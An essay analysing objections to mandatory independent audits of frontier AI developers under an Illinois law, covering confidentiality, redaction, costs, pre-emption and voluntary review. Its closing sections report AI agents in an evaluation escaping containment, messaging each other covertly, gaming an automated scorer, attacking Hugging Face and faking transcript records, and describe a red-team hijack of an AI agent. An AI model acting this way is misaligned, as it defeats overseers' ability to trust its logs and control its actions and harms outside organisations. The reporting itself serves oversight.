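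The developer can also split the audit team. Companies planning a merger often use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. In an audit, a security specialist could read the plans of the backup server while a colleague checked release dates, so that neither learned everything. This makes the lead auditor's job harder, since she must sign for conclusions based partly on records she hasn't read. She should at least question the specialist and make sure a second qualified person has reviewed any decisive evidence.

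Split teams also help prevent unintentional leaks. An expert who examines safety training at two rival laboratories can't unlearn the first laboratory's methods before visiting the second, and might reveal one just by asking a pointed question. Brundage and colleagues mention this concern about shared auditors, and note that export controls may stop some foreign nationals from seeing certain information. Assigning each expert on training methods to only one developer would reduce the risk of leaks but worsen the shortage of experts.

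Of these measures, the Illinois Act lists only on-site review and limits on notes and copies. Its list of permitted protocols is open-ended, so split teams and monitored computers should also be lawful. But the auditor is entitled to see the unredacted version of a company's published framework.

Lawyers at Latham & Watkins advise developers to write these protocols into auditors' contracts well before 2028. They think companies can fairly easily adapt existing rules, such as those for outsiders who work with model weights or try to break the safeguards. This is ordinary client advice, but it suggests that the lawyers consider secure access possible.

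If a developer still refuses to show something and can't justify the refusal, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal auditors give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. This milder response suits an honest dispute about national security, but when a company won't show its own release minutes, the auditor has good reason to suspect that they contain something damaging.

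### The record of leaks

Companies have good reason to worry about trusting professional firms with their secrets. In 2017 the *Guardian* reported that hackers had got into the email system of the accounting firm Deloitte through an administrator's account protected by a single password. Deloitte said the attack had affected very few clients. In Australia, a tax partner at PwC shared confidential government plans for laws against tax avoidance despite having signed confidentiality agreements, and colleagues used the plans to win business from multinational companies.

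AI companies, too, can have data stolen from an outside firm even when nobody breaks into the company itself. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data on some of its business customers, including names and email addresses, from Mixpanel, an analytics firm it used. The attacker didn't get any model weights or conversations.

None of these cases involved an audit of a frontier model, but they show that information can leak despite a confidentiality agreement.

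However, AI companies already show outsiders a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, described its member firms' practices for "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" outside assessments. Those firms would struggle to argue that such assessments can never be secure. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in general routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, and penetration testers, whom they pay to break into their systems.

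Gomez and colleagues describe three reviews that needed very different access:

- For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous. It worked from descriptions of the method and made recommendations without needing the weights.
- For Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR used written answers, interviews and a checklist, and rated where the evidence was strong or limited.
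- Apollo Research read the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to look for scheming. OpenAI limited how much Apollo could read and for how long.

Newer tools may eventually keep the evaluator's tests hidden from the developer and the developer's model hidden from the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, running on chips with a sealed-off area for confidential computing. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials so far have used only small systems outside normal operation, so an auditor in 2028 should probably still plan to work in a locked room.

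These examples show that useful access is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often leaks will happen. Even if thirty confidential reviews produced no leaks, the leak rate could still be almost 10% per review, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none of the thirty would leak. Leaks may also go unnoticed for years.

Even a low rate adds up. If Illinois covers eight developers, there will be 80 audits in ten years. The chance of at least one serious leak is then:

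chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^80

Here p is the chance of a leak in a single audit, and the formula assumes that audits are independent and equally risky. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 55%. If p is 0.1%, it is about 8%. Designers of access systems should therefore assume that something will eventually leak, and ensure that a leak exposes information such as release dates rather than a model.

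A developer could test its arrangements before 2028. It could hire penetration testers to attack both its own systems and the auditor's, and plant harmless fake documents among the files to see whether they turn up elsewhere. To learn how much the restrictions hinder an audit, it could have two teams audit the same few promises, one under strict limits and the other with ordinary working papers. If both reached the same conclusions, auditors would have little reason to object to the limits.

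### When the test does the damage

An outside evaluator can also cause harm without leaking anything. In 2026, misconfigured outside tests led AI models to breach real organisations that had never agreed to take part. Several of the tests involved Irregular, a security firm that evaluates how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It is unconfirmed how far Irregular and the developers were each responsible for the mistakes, so these cases are poor evidence that any one firm was careless.

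A developer's own tests carry the same danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment during a cyber evaluation, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. OpenAI then brought in outside reviewers, two METR employees and a contractor, to help explain what had happened, according to CNBC.

This danger matters much less for compliance audits, because reviewing past test reports can't start a cyberattack. An assessor who runs her own cyber tests needs stricter rules. Before the model runs, someone who didn't build the test environment should try to reach the internet from inside it. The test shouldn't begin until the developer and evaluator have agreed in their contract who isolates the network, who watches the test and who can stop it. The contract should also require both parties to warn any organisation the model reaches.

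### Papers that reach the state

Illinois is unlikely to publish a developer's secrets, mainly because officials receive the audit report already redacted. If an unredacted copy reaches them, perhaps during a lawsuit, the Act exempts it from public records requests. The exemption also covers reports of safety incidents and assessments of risks from models used inside the company. Officials must limit access to those assessments to staff who need them, and the state's yearly public report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

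The Illinois General Assembly's list of exempt records appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes reports that employees make "under Section 30", but that section is about how the Act relates to other laws, and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the reference, since the clause makes no sense otherwise, but an employee who is thinking of reporting her employer shouldn't have to rely on that when legislators could fix the mistake by changing one number.

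Officials could still deliberately share secrets. They may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks, which leaves them a lot of discretion. An exemption from public records law also doesn't protect the reports from hackers. The federal bill would put more secrets at risk, because developers would have to give the government unredacted copies of what they publish. The office that receives them would need security as good as the auditors'.

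### Who decides what the public reads

Redaction is the hardest part of the objection, because a company trusted to remove dangerous details could also remove embarrassing ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators working inside the company would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. According to Krywko, Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

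OpenAI's terms are less clear. It has called for evaluators to have editorial independence, according to an opinion column in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. Its grounds for withholding material are unconfirmed, as is who would settle a dispute. The two companies state similar principles, but Anthropic has made more commitments that outsiders can hold it to.

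Even Anthropic's terms are broader than the Illinois Act. The Act protects trade secrets, but much of a company's proprietary information isn't a trade secret. The Act also doesn't list legal privilege as a ground. That could matter if a company asked its lawyers to investigate a serious safety failure and then claimed the findings were privileged. Anthropic's terms are for voluntary evaluations, so it would need narrower ones for its Illinois audit.

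Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He goes too far, because a report on biological weapons might contain an answer that would help someone make one, and publishing it would be dangerous. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made a better objection, that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her objection is a reason to take the final decision on redactions away from the company.

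The Illinois Act lets the developer decide what to redact, at least at first. CCIA's complaint about having to justify redactions has some force, because a detailed explanation can reveal the secret. The Act therefore requires an explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a compliant document, and an improperly redacted report arguably isn't compliant. But he would first have to suspect that the redactions were improper, having seen only the redacted copy.

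Developers and auditors could agree in their contracts to a stricter rule on redactions. The public version would always include the auditor's conclusion on each duty. The company could propose to remove a detail if it named one of the grounds in the Act and the harm that publishing the detail would cause, and the auditor could accept or object. The *Financial Express* columnist suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold, and that the public version record the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. The reviewer should not depend on the company for future work. The company's board should receive the full report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that managers can't hide a finding from the directors.

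All this would fit within the 30 days that the Act allows for publication. The company could propose its redactions in the first week and the auditor could reply in the second. That would leave the reviewer ten days to settle disputes and the company about six to prepare the public version.

Suppose the auditor's draft reads: "On 14 March, 212 accounts could download the model through the backup server in Building C, which still accepts an old administrator password. The company had promised a limit of 40." The building and the password would help a thief, so they should be removed. The public version could read: "In March, 212 accounts could download an unreleased model. The company had promised a limit of 40." If the company hadn't yet fixed the flaw, the reviewer could withhold the whole passage for a few weeks and set a fixed date for publishing it. A company that replaced both sentences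 with "the auditor made observations about access management" would be abusing the redaction rule.

Readers could look for abuse of redactions by comparing what a company removes from its audit with what it reveals elsewhere. If it advertises a model's score on a cyber test in April and redacts a worse score on the same test from its audit in May, cybersecurity is a poor excuse. It is also a poor excuse for keeping a flaw redacted after the company announces that it has fixed it.

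Counting redactions would also help show whether a company is using them to hide unfavourable findings. Suppose a report has redactions in 5 of its 50 favourable findings (10%) and 6 of its 10 unfavourable ones (60%). There may be an innocent reason for the gap, since a finding about a security hole contains more details that a thief could use. A fairer comparison would include only findings about security, or only those about governance. If the gap remained, the reviewer should reread the original text of the redacted passages.

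### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also control what an auditor learns by controlling what its staff may tell her. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported both accounts, but the third employee's account is unconfirmed.

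Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him, Korbak and outsiders. He feared that staff would stop engaging with evaluators and that OpenAI would cut corners on safety in private. OpenAI disputed his account and said that close collaboration with independent safety organisations was still a core part of its safety work.

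The two accounts could both be true. An employee who tells an evaluator something without permission may honestly think he is helping with a safety review, while the company honestly thinks he has broken its rules. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what the employees shared or opened, whether the evaluators were entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators. The evaluators could confirm what their agreements covered without revealing the information.

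An auditor should care whether employees fear for their jobs, because she relies on interviews to learn whether staff follow the written procedures, and frightened employees will just repeat those procedures to her. The Illinois Act does little about this. Its whistleblower clause protects safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it doesn't mention auditors. An engineer who shows an auditor an incident file that managers left off their list might have to rely on other laws to keep his job.

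Legislators could add the auditor to that clause. Until they do, developers could promise in the audit contract not to punish anyone for truthfully answering the auditor's questions or telling her about records she is entitled to see. The promise should cover an engineer who tells her which file to ask for, so that she can read it in the locked room, but not one who sends model weights to the auditor's private email address. The developer should also have to tell her promptly if it disciplines anyone she has interviewed, so that she can ask why before she signs the report.

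## Cost, delay and overlapping state rules

Auditors charge a fee, and locked reading rooms, split audit teams and outside reviewers of redactions add to the bill. People who call audits a burden may mean these expenses, company staff time, late releases, penalties and lawsuits, or repeat audits for several governments. Each needs its own estimate, because a company could easily afford the fee and still lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delay.

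In her Illinois testimony, NetChoice's Bos argued, without giving figures, that compliance takes money away from "advancing AI capabilities and safety research", that investors would put a lower value on companies whose audit costs they couldn't predict, and that startups would suffer more than large rivals.

Bos's first claim is true of any expense, including advertising. An audit that reveals an untested model is itself safety work, so the money isn't simply taken away from safety. She would need to show that the same money and people would have reduced risk more elsewhere.

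### What a $5 million fee would mean

Nobody has completed an Illinois audit, so any fee estimate is a guess. At $500 an hour, an audit of 6,000 hours, the middle assumption in the earlier estimate of specialists needed, would cost $3 million, and one of 12,000 hours would cost $6 million. Audit costs in other fields vary widely. The US Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment under CMMC, its security scheme, would cost a contractor a little over $100,000. Microsoft pays Deloitte tens of millions of dollars a year to audit its accounts.

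The table uses an invented fee of $5 million a year. The federal bill measures size over 36 months, so the last two rows show its thresholds divided by three, to give annual figures.

| Developer | Yearly amount | Fee as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Just over the Illinois threshold | $500 million in revenue | 1% |
| Very large company | $65 billion in revenue at its current rate | Under 0.01% |
| Just over the federal bill's lower threshold, by revenue | $16.7 million in revenue | 30% |
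| The same developer, by spending | $333 million in AI spending | 1.5% |

The last two rows describe the same company. The fee is 30% of its revenue, but the company is funded by investors and already spends twenty times its revenue on AI, so spending is a better measure of what such a company can afford.

Past spending can also be a poor guide to what a laboratory can afford. Suppose a laboratory spends $900 million on AI in 2027, then runs short of money and spends $60 million in each of the next two years. At the end of 2029, its three-year total would still be over the $1 billion threshold, and the fee would be more than 8% of its yearly spending. Congress could exempt a company that has stopped training frontier models and whose spending has collapsed. The revenue half of the federal test is harder to defend, because it exempts a laboratory that has spent $5 billion and earned almost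 nothing, even though that laboratory could easily pay for an audit.

Bos's claim about startups is weak in Illinois, where the law firm Akerman expects the revenue threshold to limit the Act to perhaps a dozen companies. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, but they don't have to buy an audit.

A growing company does face a sudden cost when its revenue crosses the $500 million threshold. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, compares audits to a "tollbooth" at the entrance to the frontier tier. Suppose a developer's revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million and it keeps a fifth of the increase as profit. It earns an extra $400,000 but owes an auditor $5 million, so it might well postpone a contract until January to stay below the threshold. Illinois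 could make the increase in cost more gradual by requiring a full audit only every second year until revenue reaches $1 billion, with a shorter check of releases and incidents in the years between.

Investors would notice the fee, but it shouldn't deter many of them. An investor who wants a 10% yearly return would treat a permanent cost of $5 million a year as a loss of about $50 million in value. If a developer at the Illinois threshold is worth ten times its revenue, or $5 billion, the fee would lower its value by 1%. Bos is right that investors dislike costs they can't predict, but the first few developers to publish their audit fees would remove much of that uncertainty.

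### What happened under Sarbanes-Oxley

A fee estimate can still be badly wrong about the total cost. The best-known example is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that also created the accounting oversight board. It requires managers of listed American companies to assess each year whether their internal controls would catch errors in the accounts. One such control is a rule that nobody may both approve and pay an invoice. The company's outside auditor must then give a separate opinion on the controls. The Illinois requirement is fairly similar because the auditor must also assess internal controls in detail.

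In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forecast that the managers' part of this work would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor's fee. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. That consisted of $1.34 million for 27,000 hours of staff time, $1.72 million for outside help and other purchases, and $1.30 million for the auditor.

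Even without the auditor's fee, the average reported cost was more than thirty times the SEC's forecast. The comparison exaggerates the SEC's error, because the surveyed companies had average revenue of about $5 billion, while the forecast also covered small companies. The association's members also had an interest in reporting high costs. Still, these two factors are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

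Auditors caused part of the expense. They weren't sure how much checking the rules required, so they cautiously tested many controls that could hardly have affected the accounts. In 2007 the accounting oversight board replaced its auditing standard and told auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. In a later SEC survey, companies subject to the full requirement reported that their average cost had fallen from $2.87 million before the change to $2.33 million after it. Some of the drop probably came from experience, since companies had already done the initial work of documenting their controls.

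Small companies paid the most relative to their size. The Government Accountability Office found that, among companies that had complied by 2004, those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement that auditors assess the smallest companies' controls, and in 2010 Congress exempted those companies permanently. Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years in 2012, and the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue in 2020. Managers at all these companies still have to assess the controls themselves.

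Researchers disagree about whether the benefits justified the cost for small companies. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the size limit. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, but compliance lowered their market value on balance. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that companies exempt from the auditor's check saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 but lost $719 million in later earnings because some had failed to disclose, and presumably to fix, weak controls.

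The findings may be compatible, because Iliev studied the expensive early years and Ge and colleagues mostly studied the cheaper system that followed. The later estimate also depends on the researchers' guess about which companies were hiding weaknesses. The case for section 404 is easier to make for large companies, since they spent a much smaller share of their revenue on it.

An AI developer that budgets only for the auditor's fee would repeat the SEC's mistake. In the 2005 survey, the total cost was about 3.4 times that fee. At that ratio, a $5 million fee would mean a total cost of about $17 million, or 3.4% of revenue at the Illinois threshold. At the federal bill's lower threshold, it is 5% of yearly AI spending and about equal to a year's revenue.

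The true ratio may be lower in Illinois, because developers there must write and follow a safety framework whether or not anyone audits it, and California already requires one. It could be higher if auditors don't know how much checking the law expects and test everything to protect themselves. Clear criteria would therefore save money and make reports more consistent.

### Staff time and legal exposure

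For a safety team, the staff time an audit takes may matter more than what it costs. If the company's staff work two hours for every hour the auditor works, a 6,000-hour audit would take 12,000 hours of their time, the equivalent of seven and a half people working full-time for a year. If all those hours came from a team of 100 safety researchers, the loss would be noticeable. But lawyers and administrators can collect release dates, access logs and minutes, so the researchers should mostly have to explain technical decisions.

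Companies could settle this argument by recording the hours their staff spend on audits. The Illinois Act doesn't require audit reports to state the fee or the company's staff time, but the state could ask developers to disclose both for the first two years, with the hours broken down by department. Few people would object to an audit that took 2% of researchers' time and found that the company had released a model without running a promised test. If the audit took 20% of their time and found a misdated form, the legislature should shorten it.

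Developers also face small charges and larger legal risks. Latham & Watkins notes that Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. If these charges totaled $2 million a year and eight companies paid equally, each would owe $250,000.

Akerman reports that the chief executive of Chamber of Progress, a trade association, described the Illinois system as "all liability and no standards". Only the attorney general can seek the Act's penalties, but Akerman considers it an open question whether private litigants could use a violation to support other claims, such as those under consumer protection law. If they could, a published audit report would give them useful evidence, and a bad report might cost far more than the penalty.

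The federal bill carries more risk for small companies. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million. That is nearly two years' revenue for a company at the lower threshold, and six times the hypothetical fee. A court might impose much less, but Congress could remove the risk by capping the total penalty at a share of the company's AI spending.

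### When a review can delay a release

An annual compliance audit covers what a company has already done, so no release has to wait for it. Suppose an auditor discovers in February 2029 that a developer released a model in June 2028 without a promised test. By then, customers have been using the model for eight months. The developer may hold its next release until the test is finished, but its own promise will be the reason for that delay. If it thinks the promise was too strict, it can change its framework and publish the reason.

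An audit could still slow a release indirectly if the same few people have to both answer the auditor's questions and prepare the launch. The developer and auditor can usually avoid this by scheduling interviews for a quieter month.

A review that must come before release can cost a company much more than the audit fee, because it delays revenue. Suppose a new model would bring in $200 million a month. A 45-day wait would delay $300 million in revenue, sixty times the hypothetical audit fee. The company would recover some of it later, but it might permanently lose customers who bought a rival's model in the meantime.

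Two of the companies that supported the Illinois audit have proposed reviews of this kind. In June 2026 OpenAI suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but couldn't block a model, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

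Khan objects that OpenAI's deadline would weaken the review most when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. If the deadline were 30 days and CAISI needed 40, OpenAI's rule would let a company release its model ten days before the results were ready. An extension would delay the release by those ten days, which would cost the company about $67 million in the example above. Whether that is too much depends on how likely the tests are to find something dangerous.

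The Illinois Act doesn't require approval before release. The upper tier of the FRONTIER Act doesn't either, although a cautious company might wait for its IVO's opinion. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could delay a release by issuing emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risks. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

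In the same example, a provisional order followed by a final order could keep a model off the market for 135 days and postpone $900 million in revenue. That would be a serious mistake if the danger weren't real. But this is an objection to the emergency power, which Congress could remove or narrow without changing the audits.

### How many audits?

No developer faces duplicate state audits today, because Illinois is the only state that requires one. Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The first description is more accurate for now. Latham & Watkins expects that companies already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments to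 meet the Illinois requirements, except for the audit.

State rules can differ without conflicting. California gives a developer 15 days to report most safety incidents and Illinois gives it 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Conflicts do occur in other areas. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they would use to do it. Audit laws could conflict in a similar way, for example if one let a company keep all its records on its premises and another required the auditor to take copies.

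More states may pass audit laws. Utah legislators are considering whether to require audits, and Michigan had a bill in 2025. The 2025 memo *AI Audits* proposes that developers keep one file of evidence for each model, run one audit cycle that meets the earliest deadline, and add whatever each state requires. The Michigan bill, for instance, would have required audit teams to have expertise in corporate compliance as well as model safety. A developer could hire one team that met every state's requirements.

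How much this would save depends on how much of the work auditors can reuse:

total cost = F × (1 + (n − 1)(1 − r))

If one audit costs $5 million, entirely separate audits for five states would cost $25 million. If 80% of the work carried over to each further state, the total would be $9 million. The memo is only a plan and includes no measurement of how much work carries over, so the first state to follow Illinois should ask the same auditor to record which work she had to repeat. A state could also agree to accept an Illinois report.

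### The case for one federal rule

Even some supporters of state laws would prefer a single national one. An AI model is the same in Chicago and Houston, and a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that no state has. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, said "the states shouldn't be doing this" but argued that they had no choice because Congress hadn't acted, according to Akerman.

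CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, which is CCIA's own assumption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is nearly useless as evidence about audits. If eight developers each paid $5 million a year for audits from 2028 to 2035, they would spend $320 million in total.

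A federal law could prevent duplication by overriding state law (pre-emption). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois Act among the laws the clause is aimed at, even though Illinois has already passed it and the clause says "new". States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law.

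That clause is now changing. On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill that would override weaker state laws but let more protective ones stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text wasn't out. The change has a better chance with Democrats about to control both chambers, but it is unlikely to pass quickly. Keith reports that at the panel on 1 December, neither Utah state representative Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, so the Illinois audit duty may well start before any federal one.

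To avoid duplication, Illinois counts a developer as complying with its Act if the developer complies with a designated federal rule. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A federal scheme of voluntary reviews wouldn't qualify, because it wouldn't require an audit. A developer that broke a designated rule would also violate the Illinois Act, so the state could act even if the federal government didn't.

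The table shows how these clauses would work for a large developer that isn't big enough to need an IVO.

| What Congress does | What Illinois does | Audits the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps its law | One, for Illinois |
| Requires an audit and overrides state audit laws | Has no say | One, federal |
| Requires an audit but lets stricter state laws stand | Accepts the federal audit as equivalent | One, federal |
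| Requires an audit but lets stricter state laws stand | Rejects the federal audit | Two |
| Overrides state audit laws without requiring an audit | Has no say | None |

A developer would therefore need two audits only if Illinois refused to accept the federal one. The state might have grounds to refuse, since its own audit covers transparency duties that the July federal audit leaves out. The federal audit would be stricter in other respects, such as access to staff and systems. Congress should specify whether a state law has to be more protective as a whole or only on a particular point. Otherwise a company could spend more on litigating that question than on a second audit.

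### Pre-emption before there is a replacement

Replacing state laws with a single federal rule protects nobody if Congress never passes the federal rule. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that would have put nothing similar in their place. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, the broader proposal behind the FRONTIER Act, combined a federal system with a three-year ban on many state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier AI safety, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

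Even if Congress requires audits, there can be a gap if the law bans state audits before its own requirement begins. Suppose the July version of the FRONTIER Act had become law on 1 October 2027 and the ban on state audits had begun immediately. The Illinois audit duty, due to start in January 2028, would never have taken effect, and the federal one wouldn't have begun until October of that year. The gap would grow if the Commerce Department wrote its rules late or couldn't hire the staff to enforce them. Khan makes the same criticism of OpenAI's plan, which would override state laws while the federal government still had to develop many of its standards and test methods.

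Congress could prevent the gap by keeping each state duty in force until developers have published their first federal audits. Developers might have to prepare for two systems for a few months, but they would then have a single rule to follow. A trade association that wants uniformity and doesn't object to audits should readily accept this.

The Trump administration has also tried to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Butler's organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court could still strike one down. Akerman thinks a claim that the Illinois Act burdens interstate commerce would be hard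 to win, because the Act doesn't favour Illinois consumers over those in other states and the Supreme Court has urged caution in such cases. If the claim succeeded before Congress acted, no American law would require frontier audits.

### Would developers leave?

Bos predicted that frontier AI development would move to "more hospitable jurisdictions". She named no company that planned to move, and the best-known developers already have their headquarters outside Illinois. A developer that left would still have to be audited unless it also stopped serving Illinois, because the Act also covers companies that only deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

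A company just over the threshold might consider leaving Illinois to avoid the audit. Suppose it has $500 million in revenue, earns 2% of it in Illinois and keeps a fifth of that as profit. Its annual profit from Illinois would be $2 million, less than the $5 million cost of the audit. On the same assumptions, staying becomes worthwhile once total revenue passes $1.25 billion. A company with $65 billion in revenue would give up $260 million in profit to save $5 million. A company that left might also lose business elsewhere, since a national customer with an office in Chicago might switch entirely to a rival. Still, the example supports a gentler rule for companies just over the threshold, and a federal audit requirement would prevent companies from avoiding audits by leaving a state.

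Sarbanes-Oxley fits this pattern. In *Regulation and Bonding*, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) examined whether the law drove foreign companies to list their shares in London instead of the United States. They found no change among large companies choosing between the main American exchanges and London's main market, but small companies became less likely to choose America. A company can choose a different stock exchange much more easily than it can give up customers, so an AI audit requirement should have a weaker effect.

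Losing ground to foreign rivals is a more serious worry, but the fee would add very little to that risk. A large foreign developer that operates its model in Illinois must meet the same audit requirement, although the state might struggle to collect a penalty abroad. A rival that stays out of Illinois saves $5 million, which is little compared with the cost of building a frontier model. If a foreign company publishes its model's weights and an American firm runs the model, it is unclear whether the Act would apply to the foreign company. Legislators should clarify this before 2028.

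A long wait for government approval or the theft of training methods could help a developer's rivals much more than an audit fee would. If a developer withdrew a model from Illinois but kept selling it in Indiana, that would be evidence that the audit itself drives companies away. If the developer withdrew the model from both states, the audit probably wasn't the reason.

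## Whether voluntary review is enough

An opponent of mandatory audits can accept that audits are useful and affordable but still see no need for a law. Leading developers already invite outsiders to examine their models, and they can improve the terms from one review to the next. On this view, a law would commit everyone to methods that are still poor.

Voluntary reviews have found problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test that no law required. The company let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, attack ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on any website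 where the user had logged in.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the flexibility of voluntary commitments. Developers can choose their own auditors, and the auditors don't need a government licence. The audits may reveal a bad procedure before anybody gets hurt. If something goes wrong, they will help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato also thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke a public promise.

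Auditing provides most of these benefits whether or not a law requires it. Illinois also lets developers choose unlicensed auditors, so Cato's point about licences applies only to the federal bill's licensed IVOs. The worry that a mandate would lock in poor methods is also weak in Illinois, because the Act prescribes no tests and directs auditors to follow best practices, which can change. The argument against a mandate therefore depends mostly on whether voluntary review is already enough.

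### Six days at OpenAI

The best example of voluntary review so far followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had tens of thousands of AI agents working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when some broke out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and asked the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behavior.

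Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reached an agreement with the company on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models to analyse the data.

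They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been exchanging messages through a shared tool for installing software. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the answers, a check OpenAI had never switched on, so they needed a way to make the answers look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

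In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record so that they appeared to run one command while running another. METR saw only small trials of this technique but could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. An auditor who relies on a company's logs may therefore have to consider whether the company's own models have altered them.

The investigators got better data because OpenAI cooperated. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. After they pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. An auditor with a legal right to "reasonably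 necessary" materials might have spent weeks arguing over which materials qualified.

But the investigation was severely limited. OpenAI set the dates it covered, which ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. They did not examine whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. They couldn't query the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident.

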